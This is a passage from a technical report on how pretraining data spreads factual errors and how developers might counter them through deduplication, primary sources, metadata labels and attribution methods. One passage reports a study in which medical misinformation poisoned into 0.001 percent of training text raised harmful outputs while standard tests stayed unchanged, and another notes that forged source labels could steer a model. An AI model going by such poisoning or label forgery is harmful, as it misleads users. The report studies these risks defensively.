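A developer could also drop entire categories that are mostly secondary, such as blogs and general web pages. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects performance, though on models that are now long out of date. They trained nine 1.5-billion-parameter models on the Pile, a public corpus with labelled parts, leaving out a different kind of source each time. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on 27 question sets. The table shows the percentage change in performance relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

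| Source left out | Share of corpus | All questions | Biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −4.6 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −5.8 |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | −0.9 |
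| Social media | 1% | +0.4 | +0.1 |

Removing the web crawl hurt performance most overall, while removing legal texts or academic papers made little difference. But none of the question sets was about law, and general knowledge helped on most of them. The biomedical column better shows what original sources contribute. Removing PubMed hurt performance on those questions more than removing a web crawl nearly twice its size.

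A quality filter can reduce the amount of one kind of text in a corpus without anyone intending it. Longpre and colleagues found that the classifier Google used for its PaLM model rated Wikipedia highest and gave low scores to PubMed, academic papers and code. But using it to remove the lowest-scoring 9 percent of a web corpus improved biomedical answers by 6.1 percent, so some filtering helps even in fields whose own literature scores badly.

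More recent comparisons also favor variety. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports results for test models trained on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, another filtered web corpus with more conversational text. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave better results on exam questions, and training on DCLM gave better results on common-sense ones. A mix of 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM came close to the better of the two on most tests. None of these comparisons measured how often the models misstated a primary source, so they show how dropping a category hurts performance but not whether it reduces such errors.

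### Merging copies

Merging copies can reduce an error's share even when the developer doesn't know which pages are wrong. Suppose the 60 wrong pages in the example come from 4 texts and the 140 correct ones from 70. Keeping one copy of each text leaves 4 wrong texts out of 74, or 5 percent. If the 140 correct pages come from only 10 texts, merging leaves 4 wrong texts out of 14, or 29 percent, barely below the original 30 percent. If they come from 5 texts, the error's share rises to 4 out of 9, or 44 percent.

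In general, if W wrong pages come from w texts and C correct pages from c texts, merging lowers the wrong share when

W/w > C/c,

that is, when the average wrong text has more copies than the average correct one. In the three cases above, each wrong text has 15 copies and each correct text has 2, 14 or 28. Merging therefore works well against one popular blog post that hundreds of sites have reprinted. It can backfire when the popular text is an accurate encyclopedia entry and the mistakes are scattered over many originals.

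The condition also depends on what the software recognises as a copy. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, a method that estimates what share of the distinct five-word sequences in two pages occur in both. If that share is s, their settings match the pages with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

This gives a 92 percent chance of a match for s = 0.8, 56 percent for s = 0.7 and 5 percent for s = 0.5. Changing one word in ten on a page changes half of its five-word sequences. The two versions then share only a third of their combined sequences, and the chance of a match drops to about 0.2 percent.

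So the method finds reprints but misses light paraphrases, and most errors spread through writers who restate the claim in their own words. If all 60 wrong pages were paraphrases and the 140 correct ones were exact reprints of 10 texts, merging the duplicates would leave 70 texts, 60 of them wrong. A developer could instead group pages by the claims they make, using the methods for detecting copied evidence described earlier, but would have to extract the claims first.

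Penedo and colleagues also found that more merging does not always help. FineWeb combines 96 snapshots of the web taken over about a decade. When they merged copies across all of them, starting with the newest, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90 percent of their text, and the trained models hardly improved. For a snapshot from 2013, a model trained on the text that merging kept did worse than one trained on the text it removed. The kept text had more advertisements, keyword lists and bad formatting. Apparently good pages stay online and turn up in later snapshots, while much of the junk appears only once.

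Merging copies only within each snapshot kept 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and gave better models. However, a page repeating an error since 2013 can appear in the corpus dozens of times, while a correction from 2023 appears only a few times.

Developers also have to choose which copy of a duplicated document to keep. Parmar and colleagues tested this with two-billion-parameter models. Average accuracy was 60.5 percent when they kept the oldest copy, 60.0 when they chose at random and 58.9 when they kept the newest. They don't explain the difference. If an author has since corrected a page, keeping the oldest copy would preserve the mistake, so a developer who cares about accuracy might make an exception for pages with a correction notice.

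### Adding and repeating originals

The third option is to add correct text, which is slow work if duplicates haven't been merged. The unmerged corpus has 60 wrong pages, and reducing their share to 10 percent takes 400 new correct pages. Merging leaves 4 wrong texts in 14, and reaching the same share then takes 26 new ones. Peng and colleagues likewise recommend removing duplicates before selecting text for quality or adjusting the mix of subjects.

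The best source of correct text about a ruling is the ruling itself. Parmar and colleagues suggest CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions, and the Pile already included legal texts and PubMed. Many countries publish their statutes and regulations on official sites. These collections need some cleaning. If a developer includes the official report of *Santa Clara* without separating the headnote from the opinion, the corpus gains another copy of the error, this time from a highly trustworthy source.

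Developers also have to decide how often the model should see each original. Parmar and colleagues compared ways of setting the mix for an eight-billion-parameter model. The best was UniMax, which spreads training as evenly as possible over the sources but limits how many times the model sees any of them. With a limit of one pass it scored 67.1 percent, compared with 65.9 for weights people chose by judgement. Allowing two or four passes lowered the score to about 66.5. Giving small collections a larger share therefore helped, but repeating them didn't. However, the researchers had more text than they could use, and a developer with only one copy of an important opinion might reasonably repeat it.

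Results from adding legal text are mixed. Peng and colleagues further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on legal pages that their classifier had rated highly. Its score rose from 25.5 to 35.5 percent on international law and from 22.2 to 24.1 on jurisprudence, but fell from 33.9 to 24.7 on professional law. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model ended near chance on two of the three. The pages may have been mostly secondary sources, and a larger model trained on actual court opinions could do much better.

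Adding Harlan's opinion to the corpus also does not directly change the most common continuation of "In *Santa Clara* the Supreme Court held that", because the opinion does not contain those words. To answer from the opinion, the model has to connect a long argument about fences with a short question in ordinary language, whereas the blog posts that repeat the headnote already give an answer in ordinary language.

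### Rewriting originals in plainer forms

A developer can supply the missing link by having a language model turn each original into questions and answers, short summaries or lesson notes. In *grounded rewriting*, the model has the original in its input, and a second step deletes any sentence the original doesn't support. For example, the question "On what ground did the Court decide *Santa Clara*?" might be paired with the answer "The state board had no power to include the fences in its valuation." Slocum and colleagues' work on implanted facts suggests that this should be effective, since the model being trained would see varied documents that state the claim directly. Rewritten opinions would also be more likely to pass a style filter.

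Rewriting is already common, but it often has few safeguards. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that earlier projects rewrote web pages in Wikipedia's style without explicit rules about how much the model could change. They also accept that their own rewritten pages must contain inaccuracies, even though they told the model to preserve the information.

If a model gets 2 percent of statements wrong, a summary containing 20 statements has a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of including at least one mistake. A check that catches half of the mistakes lowers this to about 18 percent. A model may also repeat the same mistake. For example, one that has learned the headnote's version of *Santa Clara* may insert it into a summary of an opinion that never mentions it, and may do so in every format it produces. This would create a new consistent error attributed to the primary source, and Krestnikov's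 experiments suggest that consistent errors are the hardest kind for training to overcome. Using several unrelated models for the rewriting would make the mistakes less uniform, though models trained on the same web text may still share some of them.

Rewriting can also drop qualifications. A summary that turned "may represent early changes" into "are early changes" would repeat one of the distortions Greenberg found in the amyloid literature.

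### Checking pages against the sources they cite

The remaining option is to look for the wrong pages directly, and medical research suggests how thorough that search must be. In 2025 Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a model's training text. According to the review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing or adding just 0.001 percent of the text raised the number of harmful completions by 4.8 percent on prompts designed to provoke them. Scores on standard tests did not change, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

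Even 0.001 percent of a corpus the size of FineWeb is 150 million tokens, about seven times what Slocum and colleagues used to implant each false fact. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* says having experts screen all the training text would be "impractical and prohibitively expensive".

Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases that record facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The review gives a recall of 91.9 percent, meaning that the check caught that share of the harmful answers. It gives a precision of 81.3 percent, meaning that about one flagged answer in five was harmless. It also gives an F1 score, which combines the two as

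F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

of 85.7 percent. These numbers don't fit together, because the formula gives 86.3. A precision of 80.3 percent would fit, so the review has probably copied one digit wrongly.

This check catches bad answers after training but does not change the corpus. It also depends on a good database of facts, which medicine has but case law lacks. If the whole literature accepts an error, the database may contain it too.

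When a page cites a ruling or study, a developer can compare the page with the original. Software finds the citation, retrieves the original, picks out the relevant passages and uses a language model to judge whether they support the claim. The three-step method that Sarol and colleagues tested on models from 2024 caught about 51 percent of known errors. If it also wrongly flagged 20 percent of correct pages, it would remove about 31 of the 60 wrong pages and 28 of the 140 correct ones in the 200-page example, lowering the share of wrong pages from 30 to 21 percent. A checker that caught 90 percent of errors and wrongly flagged 5 percent of correct pages would lower it to about 4 percent. The models of late 2026 may well come closer to the second checker, but someone would have to measure that on legal text.

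Cost limits how widely developers can do this. Peng and colleagues paid $13,858 to have GPT-4 rate 35,700 documents, or about 39 cents each. At that price, rating a million legal pages would cost about $390,000, and checking them against long opinions would cost more, although prices have fallen since. Developers of style filters avoid most of this expense by training a small model to imitate the large one. That works because the small model can judge style from the page alone. To check whether a page describes a ruling correctly, it would also need to read the ruling.

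The most serious loss is sound commentary. An article like Harkins's quotes the false headnote many times to refute it, and a crude checker could flag every quotation. Other true statements have no support in the original. Corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment because later courts decided so, but that statement isn't in Harlan's opinion. Similarly, the report of a drug trial usually doesn't mention a flaw that a critic found years later. A developer can reduce the damage by removing only claims that the original contradicts, and by labeling doubtful pages instead of deleting them.

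## Labelling training documents with their source

Labelling lets a developer keep a doubtful page in the corpus while giving the model some information about its source. This method, called metadata conditioning, can take very little extra work because most web corpora already record each page's address. How models use that information is still an open question.

### Choosing and placing a label

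The developer first picks a label, which might be the site's domain (en.wikipedia.org), the page's full address, a score from a quality filter, or a document type such as "court opinion". The developer then decides where to put it. A language model reads from left to right, so a label in front of a document can affect how the model predicts every word that follows. A label at the end can't affect those predictions, but the model has to predict the label from the text, which may train it to keep track of the document's subject or quality.

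Whether the label counts in the loss depends largely on its position. Developers usually leave a label at the start of a document out of the loss, since the model gains little from learning to predict web addresses. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found that including it slightly lowered test scores. A label at the end has to be included, because its purpose is to train the model to predict the source.

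Some training text must have no label, because users don't start their questions with a web address. When Gao and colleagues labelled every document and then tested the model without labels, it averaged 50.3 percent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Leaving the last 10 percent of the training text unlabelled raised the average to 56.7. Scattering the same share of unlabelled text throughout training gave 56.4.

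A formula in *Steerable by Design* (2026) helps to explain what a label changes. Without one, the model has to guess the source f from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text), summed over all f.

In the invented *Santa Clara* corpus from the start of this report, 10 of 100 passages continued with the fences and 90 with corporations being persons. Suppose that 12 of the passages come from history journals, and that 9 of those 12 continue with the fences, as does 1 of the other 88. Without information about a question's source, a model gives the fences a probability of 0.12 × 9/12 + 0.88 × 1/88, or 10 percent. If the question's wording implies a 50 percent chance that it comes from a history journal, the probability rises to 38 percent. If a label identifies the source as a history journal,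 the probability is 75 percent.

Without a label, even a model that predicted the corpus perfectly would give the fences 10 percent. Labels can improve that answer only if they change what the model learns in some other way. For example, they might help a model with limited capacity store the better documents.

### Useful facts among random junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. These details were chosen mostly at random, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. They trained models with the older GPT-2 design from scratch. Models trained on each biography 100 times stored about one bit per parameter, and those trained on each biography 1,000 times stored about two.

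They then made seven-eighths of the training text junk, using biographies drawn from 100 million other people. Most of these people never appeared in the text, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. The model still saw each useful biography 100 times, but it stored as little as a twentieth of what it had stored from those biographies without the junk. After 300 views of each useful biography, it still stored only a third as much as it had after 100 views without junk, and even after 1,000 views it had not quite caught up.

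Adding a single special token to the start of every useful biography repaired most of the damage. With 100 views, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 views the model matched the one trained for 100 views without junk. The model was not given the token's meaning, but evidently learned to store the text that followed it. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that domain names could do the same for real web pages.

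But this junk was random and never contradicted the useful biographies, for example by giving one of their subjects a different birthday. The model had to find the facts worth storing, whereas a model that has read two conflicting accounts of the *Santa Clara* case has to choose between them.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried junk that, like a propagated error, repeated the same facts in different wordings. They drew the junk seven-eighths from only 1,000 people, and this did not harm the model's learning of the useful biographies. Repetition evidently takes up little storage, so any damage a popular error does must come from contradicting the truth, which this experiment did not test.

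### Real and scrambled web addresses

Gao and colleagues tested domain names as labels on real web text. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM. For the first 90 percent of training, each document began with its domain name. The model's average score of 56.7 percent equalled that of a model trained on 240 billion tokens without domain names, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The method also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and it worked on two other corpora. The team ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but they give reasons to think that chance variation was small.

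They then replaced each site's domain name with a random string, using the same string every time that site appeared. The average was again 56.7. The strings did not identify Wikipedia, so the model could not have used anything it knew about Wikipedia's reputation.

This does not rule out that the model learned which sites were reliable. It could have learned how reliable the documents with each scrambled address were, as with the random tags in the earlier experiments on learned trust. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, or that knowing which documents belong together may help it organise the corpus without learning which group is best.

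Other results support the second explanation. Gao and colleagues labelled each document with a two- or three-word topic written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography". The average score was 56.6, even though these topics do not identify the source. (Writing them took about 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as training the model, so this was a test rather than a practical method.) Grouping therefore seems enough to produce the gain in test scores, and the gain is not evidence that the model learned to judge reliability.

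*Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) goes further and argues that models can't use source names at all to judge whether a source is trustworthy, because predicting the next token never required it. That claim is too strong, given the results with random tags and Schuster and colleagues' finding that models prefer institutional sources.

### Which labels help

Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL ran two follow-up studies, training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The first, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), compared full web addresses, FineWeb-Edu's quality scores, and WebOrganizer's labels for topic and format. Only the addresses sped up training. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

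That saving appeared only when each test question came after five worked examples. With the examples, addresses raised the average on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8 percent, compared with a rise from 46.7 to 46.9 without them. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi think a model needs a fairly long prompt to infer what kind of source it is continuing, and they cite artificial-language experiments by Higuchi and colleagues in which labels made models worse on short prompts. Labels therefore helped least with prompts like a user's one-sentence question about what the Court held in *Santa Clara*.

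The team also failed to reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported. When they labelled documents with domain names and trained on unlabelled text last, the average score with examples was 46.7, the same as with no labels. The two studies used different corpora, models and testing software, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

The second study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the earlier quality and topic labels had been too coarse. For example, rounded quality scores sort FineWeb-Edu into only three groups. The researchers tried replacing the rounded scores with two-digit ones, and the 576 fixed combinations of topic and format with free-form descriptions. They also tried putting each label at the end of the document. The table gives average scores on the nine tests, in percent. Scores for settings that beat ordinary training are also averaged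 over three runs.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three grades | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens | 47.1 | not tested |

Placed before the text, the two-digit quality score and the address each reduced the amount of training text needed by about 40 percent, and the free description reduced it by 20 percent. The best labels placed after the text also reduced it by about 20 percent. In that position, a fine quality score did worse than a coarse one, perhaps because training went too much towards predicting the exact number. Tests of the model's internal activity fit that explanation, showing slightly more information about quality and less about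 topic.

A model given both the address and the two-digit score learned faster at first than a model given neither, but the two performed about equally well by the end of training.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also tested the parts of the address separately. "https://" alone gave 46.6, the domain 47.2 and the rest of the address 46.9, so the full address benefited from both the domain and the rest. The rest often briefly summarizes the page, so the model can copy words from the label into its predictions. This lowers the training loss without teaching the model anything about the source.

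Putting the same five blank tokens in front of every document produced nearly half the gain of a full address, even though the tokens carried no information about the source. The model treated the tokens differently depending on the quality of the text that followed, so it had learned to distinguish some differences in quality without source labels. All the gains in the table are one percentage point or less.

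### Steering by label

A label can also go in front of a question, and the model then continues as though the answer came from that kind of source. Gao and colleagues tried this on common-sense questions, without worked examples. The model got 54.7 percent right with no label, 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9 percent with that of a trivia site. They also made up an address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com, and these raised the average from 56.7 to 57.2 percent. The same made-up addresses hardly affected a model trained without labels.

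The effect can be made stronger. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi ran the model with and without the label and exaggerated the difference between the two sets of scores:

adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label).

At γ = 1 this is ordinary steering, and above 1 it steers the model further than the labelled text would justify. With a fashion blog label and γ at 2, the researchers' model explained that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". In the *Santa Clara* example, the journal label raises the probability of the fences from 10 to 75 percent, and setting γ to 1.5 raises it to 94 percent, although the journals are no more reliable than before. The researchers warn that the adjusted numbers are no longer faithful probabilities.

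Steering therefore requires someone to know which kind of source is right about the question. A label for the official reports would help with *Santa Clara* only if the model associated it with Harlan's opinion more than with Davis's headnote. Labels also create a security problem, because anyone can type a respected address at the top of a false document. To prevent this, *Steerable by Design* sends labels through a separate channel, which the model's text can't alter.

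Li, Cai and Shen (2026) provide the closest evidence on falsehoods in *KoCo*. They had a small language model label each document by source, content and how long its information would stay valid. They trained Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model on another 8 billion tokens with these labels, and tested it on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

| Label in front of the question | TruthfulQA score |
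|---|---|
| Personal post on x.com, opinion, short-lived | 34.75 |
| 4chan, opinion, short-lived | 35.07 |
| Reddit, discussion, short-lived | 35.35 |
| None | 36.61 |
| Official documentation, instructional, long-term | 37.89 |
| Official FAQ, instructional, long-term | 40.39 |

Li, Cai and Shen conclude that the model had learned which sources are reliable. The order of the rows fits that, but the labels differ in more than reliability. The two official labels differ by 2.5 points, about twice the gap between official documentation and no label. An FAQ is hardly more reliable than the documentation, but its short questions and answers resemble the test. Leaving the source out of the training labels also lowered the score only slightly, from 36.61 to 36.32, when no label was supplied at test time.

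TruthfulQA is a poor measure of knowledge in models this small. In the paper's appendix, a model trained on only 0.8 billion tokens of ordinary text scored 50.73 on it, despite scoring badly on nearly every other test. The model had presumably not been trained on enough text to learn the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for.

*KoCo* labels whole documents, as WebOrganizer does. Its instructions to the labelling model give nature.com as an example of a primary academic source, but the site also publishes news stories and review articles. "Official FAQ" would be a fair label for the simplified tax guidance that Blank and Osofsky criticise.

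### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether labels make a model rely on a primary text rather than a false summary that appears more often, and no other work published by November 2026 appears to have tested this.

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) has the closest design. The researchers trained models on news with and without labels for web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answer depends on the place, such as which agency publishes the census, once for each of two countries. They gave both kinds of model the country and continent with each question. At three billion parameters, the model trained without labels moved toward the right answer for both countries in 21.4 percent of pairs, compared with 24.1 percent for the model trained with labels. At one billion parameters, the figures were 6.0 and 7.8 percent. Training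 with labels thus slightly improved a model's ability to choose between competing answers. But both answers were true somewhere, so the model had to match an answer to a place and never had to reject one as false. Labels also couldn't make up for a continent that was missing from the training text, which suggests that they won't replace missing court opinions either.

Slocum and colleagues tested rejection more directly by putting warnings on false documents, and the warnings mostly failed to make the model reject the false claims. However, they started from a finished model and put the same warning on every document about a false fact. The training data had no examples in which one labelled source turned out to be wrong and another right.

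A better test would start with 3,200 invented court cases, so that no model could already know the answers. Each case would have an opinion that states its holding in one plain sentence, and summaries that all give the same false holding. The opinion would appear 20 times in the corpus and the summaries 20, 80, 320 or 1,280 times, with a quarter of the cases at each level. *Layer of Truth* (2025) similarly varied the share of false statements from 10 to 100 percent. If each opinion had 1,000 tokens and each summary 200, these documents would make up about a third of one percent of a 100-billion-token corpus.

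For half of the cases, the corpus would also include exam questions with answers that agree with the opinion. A model can learn from these cases that text labelled as an opinion agrees with other documents and text labelled as a summary doesn't. The researchers would test the model only on the other 1,600 cases, which would have no such answers.

They would train four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

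- one with no labels;
- one with true labels, "court opinion" or "case summary";
- one with a random string in place of each of those two labels;
- one with the true labels shuffled among the documents, so that they carry no information.

The shuffled version is needed because even blank tokens raised scores. The random strings would show whether the model relies on the words "court opinion" or on the record. Opinions and summaries should share the same style in at least half of the cases, since models already tend to prefer formal writing. The last 10 percent of training would be ordinary unlabelled text without the invented cases. A further run could repeat the cases in that final portion, without labels, to test whether the majority account takes over again.

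After training, the researchers would ask about each holding in one short sentence, first with no label and then with each label in front. They would compare the probabilities the model gives to the opinion's holding and the false one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the opinion's holding 50, 20, 6 and 1.5 percent at the four levels. The ideal reader described earlier, who counts copied summaries as one source that is right 80 percent of the time, would give it about 92 percent at every level. If a model moved closer to 92 percent only when the question was labelled, the labels would have taught it to imitate court opinions when prompted to. If it also moved closer on the unlabelled question, and did so only in the versions with informative labels, it would have learned to give the opinions more weight.

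With 400 test cases at each level, the standard error on the share of cases in which a model prefers the opinion is at most 2.5 percentage points. Training each version three times would show how much the results vary between runs. Based on the processor time that Gao and colleagues report, all twelve runs would take about 11,000 processor hours, which a university laboratory could manage.

Two extra groups of cases would help prevent misreading the result. The first would have opinions but no summaries, to check that the model can extract a holding from an opinion. In the second, the summaries would be correct but the page labelled "court opinion" would open with a false headnote, so a model that had learned to trust the label too much would get those cases wrong.

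## Tracing a model's claim back to the original document

Labels affect a model during training. After the model has answered a question, a reader may want to know which documents state the answer (attribution), which ones led the model to produce it (influence), and which primary source they can use to check it.

The training page that most influenced a model's claim, a page that states the claim, and the original record can be three different documents. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) asked an eight-billion-parameter model where Alemayehu Shumye died, and it correctly answered Addis Ababa. Their method ranked a short biography of a different man, Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California, as the most influential training page. The model had apparently guessed the city from an Ethiopian first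 name. An obituary of Shumye would state the fact, and the original record would be a death certificate. In the *Santa Clara* case, a blog post might state the false holding in the same words as the model, while hundreds of textbooks and exam answers might have taught it to the model. The primary source is Harlan's opinion, which contradicts the claimed holding.

### Searching the training text

The simplest way to find documents that state a claim is to search the corpus for its words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all their training data. After OLMo answers a question, the system works in five steps:

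1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. It ignores stretches that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To find them, it multiplies together how common each token is and picks the lowest results, which favors long stretches with rare words.
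3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword score that rewards a document for sharing words with the question and answer, especially rare words.

The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens but takes about 4.5 seconds, because the software has sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can then look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

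In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and a user could open a matching page, see its web address and judge whether to trust it. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove what caused the output and isn't evidence that the output is true. This warning matters most for errors that have been copied from page to page. A search for the claim in the *Santa Clara* headnote could return ten pages that all repeat it, chosen at random from hundreds copied from one another. Harlan's opinion would not be among them, because it doesn't contain those words.

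Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Long passages broke up into short matches that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. A paraphrased case summary would probably cause the same problem. Ranking the whole corpus by BM25 handles rewording better because it needs shared words but not shared phrases. Both kinds of search require access to the training data, which most makers of commercial models keep private.

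### Estimating which documents changed the answer

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the answer changes. Retraining a large model takes far too much compute, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients.

Suppose the model takes one training step on document d, with a step size of η. The step changes the weights by −η∇L(d), where ∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on the document. The loss on an answer q then changes by approximately

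−η ∇L(q) · ∇L(d).

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, training on the document lowers the loss on the answer and so makes the answer more likely. Many methods add a correction for curvature, which is how the gradients themselves change as the weights move:

influence of d on q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

H is a table with a row and a column for every weight, so researchers can only approximate it for a model with billions of weights.

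A common problem is that an irrelevant page can outrank a relevant one merely because its gradient is large. Suppose a model has two weights, the answer's gradient is (2, −1), and each page's score is the dot product of its gradient with the answer's. A short, relevant page with gradient (1, −1) scores 3, while a long, irrelevant page with gradient (10, 15) scores 5. Dividing each score by the product of the two gradients' magnitudes gives 0.95 for the relevant page and 0.12 for the irrelevant one.

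Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, includes this division and three other steps. It scales down weights whose gradients are usually large, compresses each page's gradient to 65,536 numbers, and discounts directions that all questions of the same form share. Without the last step, pages that merely resemble the question's wording tend to rank too high. The compressed gradients for the team's corpus still took up 87 terabytes.

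*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first benchmark for tracing a model's claims to its training documents, using mT5-base, a small model of the time. Each method was scored by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives 1 if the first correct document is ranked first, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on. On real facts, BM25, a keyword search method that doesn't use the model, scored 0.776, while the best combination of model-based methods scored 0.677. On invented facts with varied wording, a gradient method scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.877.

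Part of the difference was *saturation*. The model already knew something about many of the real facts, so the documents' gradients were weak. The benchmark was also easy, since each method had to rank only a few hundred candidates for each fact. Chang and colleagues tested an older gradient method, TRAK, which scored 0.401 on a similar shortlist but 0.001 on all 19.6 million sentences in the collection.

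For their main test, Chang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the English part of C4, a public web corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They searched the whole corpus for passages related to 5,415 facts. To measure a retrieved passage's influence, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The last column gives the average rise for the top ten passages, in percentage points. Gecko is a search method that compares texts by meaning.

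| Method | MRR for passages that state the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model two and a half times as much. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose. So TrackStar missing the right passages can't fully explain the gap.

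Many influential passages supported the answer indirectly. For a query about the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country, the top result was a page about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For one about the native language of a man named van Scheltema, it was a page that gave Amsterdam as his birthplace. Some results were irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded. The extra training step also measures how a passage would affect a finished model, which may differ from its effect when the model first read it. As the models grew and trained for longer, the passages TrackStar ranked highest more often stated the fact, so the gap between influencing an answer and stating it may be narrower in today's much larger models.

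The team also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5 percent of them, at least one of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the model's answer, often because the answer was defensible. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key had "comedian". More often, the passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the wrong answer was a guess rather than an error copied from a document.

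### Influence when a claim has many copies

Propagated errors are hard to trace with gradient methods because many documents repeat them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from February 2026, on invented facts and varied the number of documents that taught each one. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method placed in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, the recall of TRAK, a gradient method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The recall of EK-FAC, a stronger gradient method, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25 still did well, partly because the invented facts contained unusual names.

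Yu and colleagues identified two causes. First, the gradient of the ordinary loss, −log p, shrinks as the model becomes sure of a token. It equals the gradient of another loss, −log[p/(1 − p)], multiplied by 1 − p, so a key word that the model gives a probability of 0.99 keeps only 1 percent of its weight in the score. Second, most methods average over the whole document, so hundreds of irrelevant words outweigh the few important ones.

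The team fixed this by using the other loss and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one of the harder settings, with 50 documents per fact and many decoys, a simple dot-product method had a recall of 0.01. Counting only the top tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. As a more direct test of cause, the team then removed the top-ranked documents from the 2022 benchmark and retrained the model. Removing the documents TRAK chose with the new loss lowered accuracy by 40 percent, compared with 8 percent for the old loss.

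These tests used fine-tuning and one-token answers, so they don't show that the remedy works when the output is a paragraph about a court case and the training data is a full pretraining corpus. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it traces whole model-written sentences. It reports better results than TrackStar or BM25.

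Even accurate estimates of each passage's influence can miss the cause of an error that many passages repeat. In the invented *Santa Clara* corpus, removing one of the 90 false passages lowers the false account's probability only from 90 percent to 89.9 percent (89 out of 99), but removing all 90 would eliminate the error. Someone investigating a propagated error should therefore group the copies first and estimate the influence of the whole group. This is easy with plain dot products, because the group's score is the sum of its members' scores.

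### Teaching a model to name its source

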